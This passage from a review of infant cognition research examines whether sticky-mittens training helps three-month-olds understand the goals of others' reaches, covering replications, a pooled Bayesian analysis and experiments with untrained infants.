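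This is good evidence that comparison with their own actions can help infants understand a claw, but comparison may not have been the only thing that helped. In the first experiment, the infants who lined up their reaches were also the only ones to receive toys from the claw, and they may have paid attention to its choices for that reason. The experiment also doesn't show that infants need such help. In Luo and Baillargeon's study, five-month-olds attributed a goal to a box that had nothing like fingers, without any training.

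Gerson and Woodward measured which toy infants chose, not how long they looked, which gives defenders of the own-action view another possible reply. In a 2008 study by Hamlin and colleagues, seven-month-olds tended to choose the toy they had seen an adult grasp. When she touched the toy with the back of her hand, they still paid attention to it but did not tend to choose it. So infants can notice which toy a person acts on without choosing it themselves. Similarly, infants who look longer when a box changes its target may have learned how the box behaves without understanding its goal as they understand a person's.

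This reply would also weaken some of the evidence for the own-action view, because much of that evidence comes from looking times. And infants might have social reasons not to copy a box. They may understand which toy is the box's goal and still not want that toy themselves.

Other measures suggest that infants respond to claws in ways besides looking longer at a finished event. Elsner and Adam cite eye-tracking studies in which infants sometimes looked ahead to a claw's target if the claw moved by itself or had a conspicuous effect. *The Impact of Action Effects on Infants' Predictive Gaze Shifts* describes recordings in which nine-month-olds' brain activity showed patterns associated with identifying a goal when a claw seemed about to act toward one. To test whether infants also copy a non-human agent, researchers could show them a self-propelled box that varies its approach to one of two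 toys, then let them choose a toy.

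## What sticky-mittens training changes

The seven-month-olds who lined up their own grasp with a claw's could already pick things up, so they can't show whether infants first come to understand a reach by acting themselves. Experimenters can test this in younger infants with sticky mittens, which Amy Needham and her colleagues introduced in 2002. Van den Berg and Gredebäck report that three- to four-month-olds who had played with the mittens for ten minutes a day for two weeks averaged seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five in an untrained group.

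### Playing first or watching first

Sommerville and colleagues tested whether a single short session with the mittens would change how infants see another person's reach. Of the 30 three-month-olds, 15 played with the mittens before watching the two-object reaching task. The other 15 watched first and played afterward, so they had no training when they saw the reach.

In the play session, each infant sat on a caregiver's lap at a table with a small teddy bear and a ball. After three minutes with bare hands, the infant wore white mittens with Velcro palms for 200 seconds and could pick up a toy just by swiping at it. Once the infant had held a toy for several seconds, the experimenter took it off the mitten and put it back on the table for another try.

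The reaching task used larger versions of the same bear and ball. The actor wore a white mitten like the infants' own and grasped a toy without moving it. The infants who had played first looked longer on new-goal trials than on new-path trials (p < 0.02), and 11 of the 15 showed this preference. Those who had watched first looked about equally long on both, and only four of the 15 preferred the new goal. The two groups differed reliably (p < 0.04).

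The trained infants looked longer during the first habituation trial, so playing with the mittens may have made a mittened reach more interesting. But the two groups took a similar number of trials to habituate and looked for a similar total time at test, so it's unlikely that the trained infants were just more alert.

Sommerville and colleagues also checked whether infants who did more with the mittens showed a larger effect. Among the reach-first infants, they correlated three measures from the play session with each infant's preference for the new goal on the first pair of test trials.

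| What the infant did while playing | Correlation with preference for the new goal |
|---|---|
| Looked at a toy while touching it, mittens on | 0.57 |
| Looked at the toys, mittens on | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Looked at a toy while touching it, bare hands | 0.13 (not significant) |

They concluded that organised action with the mittens mattered, rather than looking at the toys or being ahead in motor development. The correlations support this only weakly. With 15 infants at most, a correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and one of 0.18 with a true value as high as 0.6. *What's in a Mitten?*, a thesis supervised by Woodward, found instead that a minimal amount of active experience was enough for three-month-olds to understand the action. If that is right, practice beyond that minimum shouldn't make much difference.

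Infants' own play affected how they saw the actor's reach, but watching the actor first did not make them any better at handling the toys. Sommerville and colleagues suggest that infants may have had less to learn from the display, because the actor always reached the same way and never moved the toy.

Another 17 infants cried too much to finish the experiment. The losses were similar in the two groups, so they probably didn't create the difference, though the results describe only the calmer infants. A bigger problem is that the reach-first infants had already spent over six minutes with the bear and the ball and had worn the mittens, while the watch-first infants were seeing all of these for the first time. The experiment therefore could not show whether acting had helped the infants or whether familiarity with the toys and mitten would have been enough.

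### Doing it or watching it done

Biro and Leslie raised a related objection. An infant who plays with sticky mittens also sees a hand start moving by itself, touch a toy and carry it along. The same cues help older infants see a goal in the movement of a rod, and the infant's own arm might simply have displayed them well.

If so, watching somebody else use the mittens should work as well. Gerson and Woodward (2014), in *Learning from their own actions*, tested this with 60 infants of about three and a half months. All of them first spent three minutes with the toys, bare-handed. Half then played with sticky mittens for three minutes. Each of the others was paired with an infant from the mittens group and watched an experimenter in a Velcro mitten slide the same toys around the table, occasionally lifting one, for at least as long as the partner had spent looking at and touching the toys.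 The watchers saw about 66 seconds of action, while their partners had produced about 50.

In the reaching task, where the actor again wore a mitten, the infants who had used the mittens looked 5.5 seconds longer on new-goal trials than on new-path trials (p = 0.021). For the watchers, the gap was 3.4 seconds and not reliable (p = 0.15). These figures are adjusted for the length of each infant's training session. The difference between the groups was reliable (p = 0.03), which is only possible if the watchers looked longer on new-path trials. So there is no sign that watching produced a weaker version of the same effect.

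This is good evidence that familiarity does not explain the 2005 result, since the watchers had handled the same toys with bare hands and then seen a mitten move them. It is less clear what made acting better. The infants who used mittens made more separate contacts with the toys (a median of 6.5 against 3), spread over three minutes, while the watchers saw the action in one stretch. Gerson and Woodward found no sign that the number of contacts mattered, but they could not rule out an effect of the spacing. The watchers also saw an adult's hand at a distance, moving when the adult chose. A group of infants whose arms an adult guided to the toys would feel the contact without having started the movement, which would help to separate the effect of control from that of sensation.

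In a second paper, *The joint role of trained, untrained, and observed actions*, Gerson and Woodward (2014) compared three groups of three-month-olds. Every infant first tried to handle the toys unaided, and then one group received active training, one watched, and one had no further training. Gerson and Woodward again concluded that infants learn something from acting that they don't get from watching, but added that how much infants gained from watching may have depended on how active they had been with their bare hands. An infant who can already do a little with a toy might learn from seeing somebody do more, which would make the difference between acting and watching less clear-cut than it appears from the group averages.

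Similarly, in the cane experiment, ten-month-olds who had practised with the cane later understood another person's cane-pulling as a way of getting the toy, while those who had only watched did not.

### New toys

In the earlier experiments, infants had always trained with the toys they later saw the actor reach for. In another experiment in *Learning from their own actions*, 30 infants trained with a block and a smiley face, then watched the actor reach for the usual ball or bear. They spent about as long acting on their toys as the earlier mittens group had, and attended to the habituation trials just as well, but at test they showed no reliable preference for the new goal (p = 0.52).

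Gerson and Woodward take this to mean that what infants learn from a few minutes of training is tied to the situation in which they learned it. Other research gives this some support, because infants of this age often fail to carry a newly learned action from one setting to another. But the infants with new toys also did not differ reliably from the mittens group who had kept the same toys (p = 0.14), so they may have learned something weaker, which 30 infants were too few to reveal. Gerson and Woodward acknowledge this and suggest that practice over several weeks, or with more varied toys, might carry over better. Nobody had shown transfer to new toys after one short session, but it may still occur.

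### A reach over a barrier

Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, used the mittens to test whether infants also expect a person to reach efficiently if training helps them see what a reach is for. Nothing in the training could have taught them to expect efficiency.

The infants were again about three and a half months old. In three of the five experiments, they had three minutes with sticky mittens, three minutes with mittens that had no Velcro, or no play session. They then watched a version of the 1995 jumping-circle experiment. In this version, a woman in a mitten reached in an arc over a barrier, took a ball and brought it back. Once the barrier was gone, she either made the same arc or reached straight for the ball.

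In the other two experiments, all infants wore sticky mittens, but the videos differed. One group saw the barrier between the woman and the ball, while the other saw the same arcs with the barrier on the far side of the ball, where it did not block her reach. The table gives preferences in standard deviations, calculated by dividing the reported t-values by the square root of the number of infants. Positive numbers mean that infants looked longer at the needless arc.

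| Mittens | Barrier during habituation | Infants | Preference for the needless arc | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky | in the way | 20 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Not sticky | in the way | 20 | −0.33 | 0.156 |
| None | in the way | 20 | −0.25 | 0.276 |
| Sticky (repeat) | in the way | 26 | 0.69 | 0.002 |
| Sticky | beyond the ball | 26 | 0.09 | 0.663 |

Only infants who had used sticky mittens and had seen the barrier in the way looked longer at the needless arc. This effect appeared in two separate groups, which makes it more credible given the small samples. The comparison between the last two groups is weaker than it looks in the table, since it only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

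The infants who wore mittens without Velcro are a useful control because they sat at the same table with the same toys and could swipe as much as they liked. But their swipes rarely picked up a toy, so they may have swiped less than the trained infants. The trained infants might then have found the arc odd at test just because it looked unlike their own straight swipes. This is unlikely, because the infants who saw the barrier beyond the ball had the same training and saw the same test videos, yet did not find the arc equally odd. The same comparison counts against the idea that training merely made infants notice that an object had disappeared from the scene.

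The infants met no obstacles during their three minutes of play with the mittens, so they could not have learned then that a reach bends around an obstacle and straightens once the obstacle is gone. Skerry and colleagues conclude that infants already expected people to act efficiently, and that training helped them work out what the woman was trying to get. The researchers acknowledge that infants might have learned to expect efficiency earlier, by watching people or even from their own movements, but doubt that three-month-olds move in enough ways to learn it from that alone.

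### What the mittens might supply

Skerry and colleagues point out that, on the inverse-planning model, training could help infants identify a goal either by making the goal seem more likely to begin with or by teaching them what actions can achieve.

An infant could change her mind about a reach after learning that people often want toys or after learning what hands do to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks a hand movement has a 10 per cent chance of being aimed at a toy, and that a reach like the one on the stage is four times as likely if the hand is aimed at the toy as it would be otherwise. Seeing the reach raises her estimate to about 31 per cent. If playing with the mittens had first raised her starting estimate to 50 per cent, the same reach would raise it to 80 per cent. But an infant who did not know that hands can move toys would have no reason to think the reach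 more likely from somebody who wanted one, so her estimate would stay at 10 per cent.

In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) favour the idea that infants learn what hands do. When three-month-olds try to get a toy with bare hands, they mostly knock it away. Watching adults doesn't help much either, because lifting a ball depends on its weight and the force of the grip, which infants can't see. Sticky mittens make picking up a toy a much simpler event, in which the hand touches the toy and the toy moves. Liu and colleagues argue that infants can make sense of such an "action on contact" before any training, and they tested this claim with untrained infants.

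One difficulty with the idea that training supplies a motor program is that the infants never learned to grasp. The toy stuck to a mitten, and the infants mostly pushed it back and forth across the table, whereas the actor closed her hand on it. It is also unclear whether the mittens make infants better at reaching. Van den Berg and Gredebäck found the evidence for that weak, but they thought there was much stronger evidence that the mittens affect how infants see other people's actions. Infants could still have formed a rough program for swiping, linked to feeling and seeing a toy move with their hand.

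Alternatively, infants trained with sticky mittens may have learned something about themselves. Sommerville and colleagues suggest that an infant who finds she can make a toy move when she wants to might connect an inner state with an outward goal, and then attribute similar states to other people. This is close to Meltzoff's account. Skerry and colleagues point out that infants in the mittens without Velcro presumably wanted the toys too, so wanting alone can't have been enough. Infants might need to succeed sometimes to gain a sense that they can get things.

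The simplest possibility is that playing with toys makes infants pay more attention to them. An infant who pays closer attention to the bear would be more likely to notice that the hand is now on the ball.

The table compares what these explanations most naturally predict with what the experimenters found. "Yes" means infants should respond to the goal of the reach.

| What training supplies | After only watching | After mittens that don't stick | With new toys | With a barrier |
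|---|---|---|---|---|
| A motor program for the movement | no | perhaps | yes | no |
| A sense of oneself as an agent | no | no | yes | yes, if infants already expect efficiency |
| Evidence that contact moves objects | yes | no | yes | yes, if infants already expect efficiency |
| Attention to the toys | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Result** | no | no | no reliable sign | yes |

Attention to the toys is the weakest explanation of the training effect. Infants who only watched, and infants whose mittens didn't stick, also had plenty of time to get interested in the toys, but it did not help them. Attention to the ball also can't explain the barrier experiment, where the woman reached for the same ball in both test videos. It is harder to rule out that success makes infants attend to other people's *reaches*. Skerry and colleagues accept that training might work this way, with infants applying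 the efficiency principle once they are attending to the reaches.

The experiments don't clearly separate a sense of agency from causal knowledge. Infants who only watched didn't learn what the trained infants did, even though they had seen contact move the toys many times, which seems to favour a sense of agency. But infants may need to feel the toy move with their hand before they grasp the causal connection, or they may watch more carefully when they control the timing. In either case, infants would learn more about hands and objects by acting than by watching, but they wouldn't have learned anything about themselves. Training with mittens without Velcro doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because it removed both the evidence that contact moves toys and the experience of success.

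### A new path but not a new toy

Trained infants made sense of a reach that arced over a barrier, but showed no reliable sign of making sense of a reach for a new toy. A simple motor account would predict the opposite, because training should carry over to actions that require the same movement. A block is about as easy to swipe at as a ball of the same size, so an infant who has formed a motor program by moving one should be able to apply it when she sees someone reach for the other. The infants had not practised reaching in an arc over a barrier, and probably could not have done it.

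Liu and colleagues use both results to argue against the view that infants build their idea of a goal from motor experience. If training had given infants a new concept of people's goals, they should have been able to apply it to any toy. If they had known nothing about other people's actions before training, they should not have been able to deal with a barrier.

The barrier results are also hard to explain by a learned link between a movement and its effect, for the same reason. Infants could in principle learn separate links for clear and blocked paths, but they would have to experience both, and the trained infants had only experienced a clear table. Woo, Liu and Spelke count a reach over a barrier among the actions whose goals infants understand without having performed them. These infants had indeed not performed the arcing reach, but they responded to its efficiency only after they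 had picked up toys themselves.

Some motor theories avoid the problem by describing actions by their outcomes rather than by how the body moves. On such a theory, a straight swipe and an arc over a barrier can count as the same action, because both end with the ball in the hand. Skerry and colleagues consider these theories broadly compatible with their own view. But the theories make the findings with new toys harder to explain, since taking a block and taking a ball should also count as the same action.

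The two results may be easier to reconcile than they appear. In the barrier experiments, the woman reached for the same ball the infants had trained with. Infants who had learned only that a mitten can get that particular ball would know her goal, and could then expect her to reach for it efficiently, as they expect of actions in general. After training with a block, the same infants would not know the goal of a reach toward a bear or a ball. On this reading, training teaches infants something narrow, which they combine with a broad principle they already have. This fits the general-principles view well, while still allowing that infants learn from their own actions.

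The strength of the argument depends on the new-toys result, which is its weaker half. The comparison is also between separate experiments that used different tests, and an infant who can recognize a wasteful reach for a familiar ball might not recognize one for a new ball. None of these studies trained infants with one toy and then showed them a barrier and a different toy.

The actor's mitten also limits the conclusions. She wore one like the infants' in Skerry's videos and in all the reaching-task experiments that Sommerville and colleagues and Gerson and Woodward describe in detail. According to Liu and colleagues, trained infants attribute a goal to another person only if her mittens match the ones they wore. If so, a few minutes of training teaches infants what someone in a mitten is doing with a familiar toy, but they still have to learn this about bare hands.

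## How well the sticky-mittens findings have held up

Liu, Brooks and Spelke argue against the own-action view, but even they call the training experiments with three-month-olds the most striking evidence for it. It therefore matters whether other researchers can replicate the results.

Researchers have claimed that sticky mittens help infants start reaching sooner, and that the mittens change how infants see other people's reaches. Either claim could be true without the other. Most tests of the first claim involved about ten minutes of practice a day for two weeks, while most tests of the second involved about three minutes in a single session.

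### Whether mittens speed up reaching

In Needham's first study, the infants who reached more after training had also spent two weeks seeing the toys and hearing their parents' encouragement. In 2010 Klaus Libertus and Needham therefore added a comparison group of infants whose parents moved the toys and touched them to the infants' hands. Libertus, Needham and their colleagues later tried several other kinds of training. Van den Berg and Gredebäck report the share of time that infants spent reaching for or grasping a rattle.

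| Two weeks of training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky mittens | 12% | 30% |
| Parent touches toys to infant's hands | 5% | 12% |
| Encouragement only | 11% | 16% |
| Toy attached to wrist, no encouragement | 8% | 13% |
| Sticky mittens, infants with an autistic sibling | 13% | 31% |
| No training | not tested | 15% |

In *Motor training at 3 months affects object exploration 12 months later*, Libertus, Joh and Needham (2015) write that the mittens increased grasping and that passive training did not. The figures are less clear, because the mittens group started at more than twice the level of the passive group, and both groups ended at about two and a half times their starting level. The difference at the start was not statistically significant, but van den Berg and Gredebäck think it makes the effect of training hard to judge.

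The encouragement-only group is a better comparison because it started at almost the same level as the mittens group, and it improved much less. But Libertus and Needham reused the mittens group from 2010 instead of training a new one alongside it.

They also used that group to study infants' interest in faces, and saw the same children again at 15 months. At that age, the trained children held or grasped a toy for 56 per cent of a play session, compared with 32 per cent for the passive group and 28 per cent for untrained children. A Vanderbilt University report, Brobeck's *'Sticky mittens' offer clues to infant development* (2016), presented this as a possible long-term benefit of early training. But children who were already keener to reach at three months might have handled toys more a year later anyway.

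Several of the positive results depend on one group of trained infants. The infants with autistic siblings were a new group, and they made a similar gain, but the researchers again compared them with infants from the earlier studies. Two other studies with new infants found no reliable gain in reaching immediately after training. In one, though, trained infants held a toy for longer two months later (32 per cent of the time against 18). The other gave infants only nine minutes of training.

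### Mittens that don't stick

Williams, Corbetta and Guan (2015), in *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens*, tested whether the stickiness helps. Twenty-four infants a little under three months old practised reaching every day for two weeks, some in mittens that stuck to the toys and the others in mittens that didn't. Another 13 infants had no practice. Both trained groups improved, but by the last day only the infants with non-sticky mittens were reliably ahead of the untrained infants in how often they touched the toy while looking at it.

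This doesn't show that non-sticky mittens are better, because one trained group can differ reliably from the controls while the other doesn't, even when the two trained groups are much alike. But the two groups did seem to learn different things. In *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching*, Williams and Corbetta (2016) report that infants with non-sticky mittens slowed their movements over the two weeks, which suggests better control. Infants with sticky mittens sped up, perhaps because a fast swipe works well for picking up a toy that sticks.

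These mittens left the infants' fingers free, unlike the original ones. In *Sticky mittens, prickly Velcro, and infants' transition into independent reaching* (2015), Needham and her colleagues objected that the infants could touch the prickly Velcro on the toys, which might have put them off. In *Bare fingers but no obvious influence of prickly velcro* (2015), Corbetta and her colleagues replied that infants in the sticky group who touched the toys more with their fingers had become better at reaching, while how often a toy stuck made no difference. This would be surprising if the Velcro had discouraged them, although infants who were already better at reaching may simply have touched the toys more.

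Williams and Corbetta then gave 11 infants two weeks with a toy that moved and made a sound only when they touched it. These infants touched the toy more than untrained infants and infants whose toy moved and made a sound all the time. So practice can help infants learn to reach when touching a toy has a result, even if that result isn't picking it up.

### The Swedish study

The most careful test of the first claim so far is *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022). The researchers randomly assigned 96 three-month-olds in Uppsala to two weeks of sticky-mittens training at home, two weeks of watching a parent move the toys, or no training. Before and after this period, the infants did the same rattle task as in the American studies and had eight chances to reach for another toy, while sensors tracked a thumb and finger. The table shows the total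 number of trials in which each group of 32 infants reached for this second toy.

| Group | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky mittens | 83 | 124 | 41 |
| Watched a parent | 74 | 114 | 40 |
| No training | 84 | 133 | 49 |

All three groups reached more after two weeks, and the untrained infants improved slightly more than the others. Training also showed no benefit on the rattle task, in the smoothness of infants' reaches, or in how they opened their hands to grasp.

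Van den Berg and colleagues consider several reasons why the training might have failed only in their study. One is that Swedish parents have long parental leave, so their infants may have had more practice at home and been too skilled to benefit. But the infants evidently had room to improve, because before training they spent only 4 per cent of the rattle task reaching or grasping, less than any of the American groups.

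More plausibly, the parents did too little training. They gave their infants about 90 minutes on average, whereas ten minutes a day would have come to 140. The result was the same among infants who had at least an hour, but this doesn't show what the full amount would have done. The researchers also didn't visit homes repeatedly, as earlier studies had, and those visits may have reminded parents to encourage reaching. They watched only 14 families train, by video.

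The study can't rule out a small benefit, and van den Berg and colleagues say it needs repeating too. But the best-designed test found no sign of the gain that made the mittens well known. Libertus, who had reported that gain, co-wrote the study.

Needham (2021) had already replied to the 2021 review in *Learning from sticky mittens*, offering clarifications and information from a new study that she thought might resolve the apparent conflicts. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2021) answered in *Does sticky mittens training facilitate reaching and grasping development?* that they had begun their review expecting clear, strong effects, but the effects on movement were "not as strong as originally assumed".

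These doubts about reaching don't directly undermine the experiments on how infants see other people's reaches, because nobody expected three minutes of play to teach an infant to reach. But they make some explanations of those experiments less likely. If two weeks of training has no measurable effect on reaching, a few minutes probably doesn't give infants a motor program for an ordinary reach. The faster movements in Williams, Corbetta and Guan's sticky group fit the idea that infants learn a rough swipe instead.

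### How many studies support the effect on goal encoding

Van den Berg and Gredebäck base their confidence in the second claim on six independent studies, whose effects they call "clear and robust". Five have already been mentioned. In the sixth, Marta Bakker and her colleagues recorded the brain activity of four-month-olds. After training, a brain response was larger when the infants saw a hand reaching towards an object than when they saw one reaching away from it. This difference usually appears around the age when infants start reaching.

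The table shows what each study tested and how many infants used sticky mittens before the test.

| Study | Test | Infants | Trained before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerville and colleagues | two-object reaching task | 30 | 15 |
| Gerson and Woodward, *Learning from their own actions* | two-object reaching task | 90 | 60 |
| Gerson and Woodward, *The joint role of trained, untrained, and observed actions* | two-object reaching task | 72 | 24 |
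| Skerry and colleagues | reach over a barrier | 112 | 72 |
| Liu, Brooks and Spelke | reach over a barrier | 152 | 0 |
| Bakker and colleagues | brain response to a reaching hand | not given in the review | half |

Only three of the six studies used the two-object reaching task, and Woodward was an author of all three. Together they trained 99 infants before the test. Thirty of those infants then saw the actor reach for unfamiliar toys, and they showed no reliable preference for the new goal. The evidence on goal encoding, as this task measures it, therefore comes from a small number of infants and one group of collaborators.

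The 2019 study by Liu, Brooks and Spelke should not count as a separate training study, because none of its infants were trained. Van den Berg and Gredebäck seem to include it because it compared its results with those of Skerry and colleagues and found larger effects in the experiments with training. But those trained infants were in Skerry's study, which is already counted. They also watched different displays from the untrained infants, so training may not explain the whole difference.

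The remaining studies come from other groups. Skerry and colleagues repeated their main result, and Bakker's study came from Gredebäck's group in Uppsala. These studies make it more likely that mittens change something about how infants see a reach. But an infant could tell a hand reaching towards a toy from one reaching away without remembering which of two toys a person had chosen.

A study by David Rakison and Lauren Krogh suggests the change may not be specific to people. They let infants of four and a half months play with sticky or non-sticky mittens, then showed them one ball hitting another and making it move. Only infants who had used the sticky mittens seemed to notice when the causal direction was reversed. They couldn't have learned this by forming a motor program for a rolling ball, so the result fits the idea that training gives infants evidence about contact and movement. As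 in Gerson and Woodward's experiment with new toys, the benefit did not carry over to new situations.

No independent laboratory seems to have published a direct replication of the 2005 experiment. Van den Berg and Gredebäck list none, and in 2026 Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff still cite the original experiment as evidence for the effect. The Swedish researchers also used eye tracking to test how the infants in their study saw other people's actions, but left the results for a later report. None of those tests was the two-object reaching task.

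A useful repeat would need far more infants than the original 2005 experiment. The difference between the trained and untrained groups in that experiment was roughly 0.8 standard deviations, judging by its p-value and the 15 infants in each group. A repeat would need about 26 infants per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that large. But small studies with significant results tend to overestimate effects. If the true effect were half as large, a repeat would need about 100 infants per group, more than three times as many as in any of these experiments.

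### Pooling the data from three-month-olds

*Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2023) is a preregistered analysis that combined looking times from 650 infants aged two to four months, in 30 conditions from eight papers, some of them unpublished. Because Liu and Almeida had each infant's data, they could compare the effect of training with the effects of other features of the experiments.

For each infant, they calculated a preference, the same difference in looking between unexpected and expected events that Kunin and colleagues used to measure conceptual novelty. Their model then explains differences in this preference roughly as follows:

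preference = baseline + training + clear goal + visible effect + type of agent + choice of objects + age + shared differences + chance

"Clear goal" means the display left little doubt about whether the actor was after an object or a place, which habituation in the standard task leaves open. "Visible effect" means the reach changed something when the hand made contact, and "choice of objects" means the agent could see two objects before the test. The shared differences allow for the possibility that infants from the same condition, experiment or paper looked for longer or shorter times because they watched similar displays in similar surroundings.

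Liu and Almeida analysed the two-object reaching task and the barrier task separately. The table gives estimates in seconds from the simpler of their two Bayesian models. Under that model, the true value has a 90 per cent chance of lying within the range in brackets.

| Feature | Two-object reaching task | Barrier task |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky-mittens training | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.1) | 1.8 (0.3 to 3.3) |
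| Clear goal | 3.4 (0.6 to 6.5) | not included |
| Visible effect on contact | 2.3 (−1.2 to 6.6) | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) |

In the two-object reaching task, a clear goal was the only feature whose estimated effect had a range entirely above zero. In the model, the odds that a clear goal increased infants' preference were about 42 to 1, compared with about 5 to 1 for training. Liu and Almeida conclude that three-month-olds' understanding depends on how demanding the task is, and not only on their own motor experience.

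The results don't rule out an effect of training. Its most likely effect in the two-object task is positive, and the range includes a large gain of three seconds. They also don't show that a clear goal helps more than training, because the two ranges overlap considerably. In the barrier task, the model gives good evidence that training helps.

The estimate for training in the two-object task also combines infants tested with familiar toys and infants tested with new ones. All 84 trained infants came from Gerson and Woodward's experiments, and 30 of them were tested with new toys. The model has no term for whether the toys were familiar. If training helps only with familiar toys, including these 30 infants would make the average effect look smaller.

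Liu and Almeida used the 2005 experiment as the starting point for their search, but it is not among the eight papers, so the pooled analysis doesn't directly test the result that started this line of research. They left out one eligible paper, with three conditions, because they couldn't get its original data. They don't name it, but it may well be the 2005 paper, which also had three groups of three-month-olds, counting the one that watched a bare hand.

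### Features that went together

The analysis's main weakness is that the features rarely varied independently. In the two-object task, only three conditions, with 60 infants, had a clear goal. In two of them, both from Woo, Liu and Spelke, the reach also had a visible effect. No trained infant saw a clear goal or a visible effect in this task. The model therefore has to separate the features' influence by comparing papers that also differed in toys, actors and procedures.

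Liu and Almeida also tried a more complex model that allowed more fully for such differences between papers. Its estimates were much less certain. A clear goal added 4.8 seconds (range −3.7 to 13.6) and training added 1.1 seconds (range −4.5 to 6.7). A statistical comparison strongly favoured the simpler model, which means that it describes these data better for its complexity. Six papers may still be too few to tell the features apart.

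Liu and Almeida also added one of the three clear-goal conditions after preregistering their analysis plan. Woo, Liu and Spelke hadn't finished it by then, and Liu and Almeida included it because there were so few studies. They say they didn't reconsider this after seeing the results. But the strongest finding in the two-object task depends on 60 infants, and 24 of them came from this condition.

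In their main analysis, Liu and Almeida excluded 31 infants who had an unusually strong influence on the results. Fourteen of them were among the 36 infants in Luo's 2011 study, which tested whether three-month-olds attribute goals to a non-human agent. No other study in the two-object analysis used a non-human agent, so each infant in Luo's study had more influence on the estimates for that kind of agent, and being excluded doesn't mean there was anything wrong with their data. But with only 22 of Luo's infants left, the pooled analysis adds little to the evidence that three-month-olds attribute goals to non-human agents.

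Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff accept much of the criticism. They still think the training matters, but not necessarily because infants activate a motor representation when they watch someone else. In 2026, they raised the possibility that training instead gives infants conceptual, statistical or causal information. If so, infants could in principle get that information from a clear enough display, without mittens. Liu and Almeida's findings would then be compatible with the training effect, because playing with mittens and watching a clear display could both help infants work out what a reach is for.

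## What infants who cannot yet reach expect of a reach

If watching a clear display can substitute for playing with mittens, three-month-olds should be able to recognize the goal of a reach without any training. On the strongest version of the own-action view, they should fail however clear the display is. Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues at Harvard tested these predictions in two sets of experiments, one with a reach over a barrier and one with the two-object reaching task.

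### A ball that lights up when touched

Liu and colleagues ran five experiments with 152 untrained three-month-olds, using much the same barrier task as Skerry and colleagues. During habituation, a woman reached in an arc over a barrier for a ball. The height of the barrier varied, and she always adjusted her reach to it. The barrier was then removed, and she either reached in an arc again or reached straight for the ball.

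In two of the experiments she picked the ball up. In the other three she only touched it with her gloved fingertips, and the ball lit up and made a soft sound until she took her hand away. For some infants, the researchers edited this video so that her fingers stopped two centimetres above the ball, which lit up half a second later. For others, they put the barrier on the far side of the ball, where it did not block her reach. Looking times are in seconds.

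| What infants saw during habituation | Infants | Needless arc | Straight reach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand picks up ball | 20 | 18.0 | 16.8 | 0.359 |
| Bare hand picks up ball | 20 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 0.043 |
| Touch lights up ball | 20 | 15.4 | 12.4 | below 0.001 |
| Touch lights up ball, barrier beyond it | 20 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 0.032 |
| Ball lights up without contact | 20 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 0.649 |
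| Touch lights up ball (repeat) | 26 | 12.2 | 7.8 | below 0.001 |
| Ball lights up without contact (repeat) | 26 | 11.4 | 12.9 | 0.567 |

When the woman's touch changed the ball, infants looked longer at the needless arc. They did so again in a preregistered repeat, in which the researchers running the sessions didn't know which videos an infant was watching. A liking for arcs can't explain this, because infants who had seen the barrier beyond the ball looked slightly longer at the straight reach. The light and sound alone can't explain it either, because the untouched ball lit up and sounded the same way. Contact seems to matter, but the edited videos added both a gap and a delay, so it is unclear which of them affected how long infants looked.

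This is strong evidence that infants don't need to have picked things up themselves to tell an efficient reach from a wasteful one. They may still need some experience of acting, though. By knocking toys away, they may already have learned that touching a thing can change it. They are much less likely to have learned from a few clumsy swipes that a hand should go round an obstacle only when there is one.

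Liu and colleagues also mention a reviewer's simpler explanation, that infants may have looked longer at the arc because something had vanished from the hand's familiar path, without judging that the reach wasted effort. But the barrier vanished from the no-contact videos too, so this explanation requires infants to keep track of such things only when the hand makes something happen. No one has shown that three-month-olds distinguish larger from smaller detours, so the probabilistic model's prediction that a longer detour should be more surprising remains untested at this age.

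The results with the pick-up videos suggest that untrained infants in the earlier mittens training studies may have failed partly because the actor wore a mitten. Mittens may make a reach harder to understand, and the trained infants had at least got used to them. Skerry and colleagues' untrained infants saw a mittened hand and showed no reliable preference. When Liu and colleagues compared those infants with their own first two groups, the preference for looking at the arc grew as more of the hand became visible, from mitten to glove to bare hand. Liu and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and the gloved-hand and bare-hand groups did not differ reliably from each other.

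### A toy or a place

The barrier task has only one object, so infants don't have to work out which of two things the woman wants. In the two-object task they do, and someone who always reaches for the bear on the left might be aiming for either the bear or the place. People sometimes act on places. *Open-Minded, Not Naïve* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2021) gives the example of clearing a table, where it doesn't matter what is on it.

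Woo, Liu and Spelke therefore proposed that three-month-olds already see a reach as goal-directed but have no firm expectation about whether its goal is an object or a place. They tested this in five experiments, changing what infants saw during habituation. In all five, when the actor touched a toy, a bell rang and every toy changed colour. The untouched toys changed too so that a reach for a different toy at test would not bring a new colour change.

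In the table, "untouched toy" means one that the actor had not touched during habituation. Looking times are again in seconds.

| What the actor did during habituation | Infants | Untouched toy, old place | Familiar toy, new place | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached for one toy in one place | 20 | 22.00 | 22.02 | 0.875 |
| Reached for one toy in two places | 24 | 13.21 | 9.52 | 0.007 |
| Reached for two toys in one place | 24 | 7.33 | 13.23 | 0.003 |
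| Same, but with new hand paths at test | 24 | 9.25 | 14.99 | 0.036 |
| Let his hand fall on one toy in two places | 24 | 11.43 | 11.60 | 0.870 |

The first experiment added colours and a bell to the standard task. Infants looked equally long at both test events, so a visible effect isn't enough to make three-month-olds respond like six-month-olds in this task.

In the second experiment, the toy the actor wanted alternated between the middle of the room and one side. At test it stood on the other side, where he had never reached. Infants looked longer when he went to a familiar place for the other toy, which suggests that they saw the original toy as his goal. In the third experiment, he always reached to the same side, where two toys alternated. A third toy then appeared there, and infants looked longer if he reached somewhere else than if he reached for this toy. They now seemed to expect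 him to keep going to the same place.
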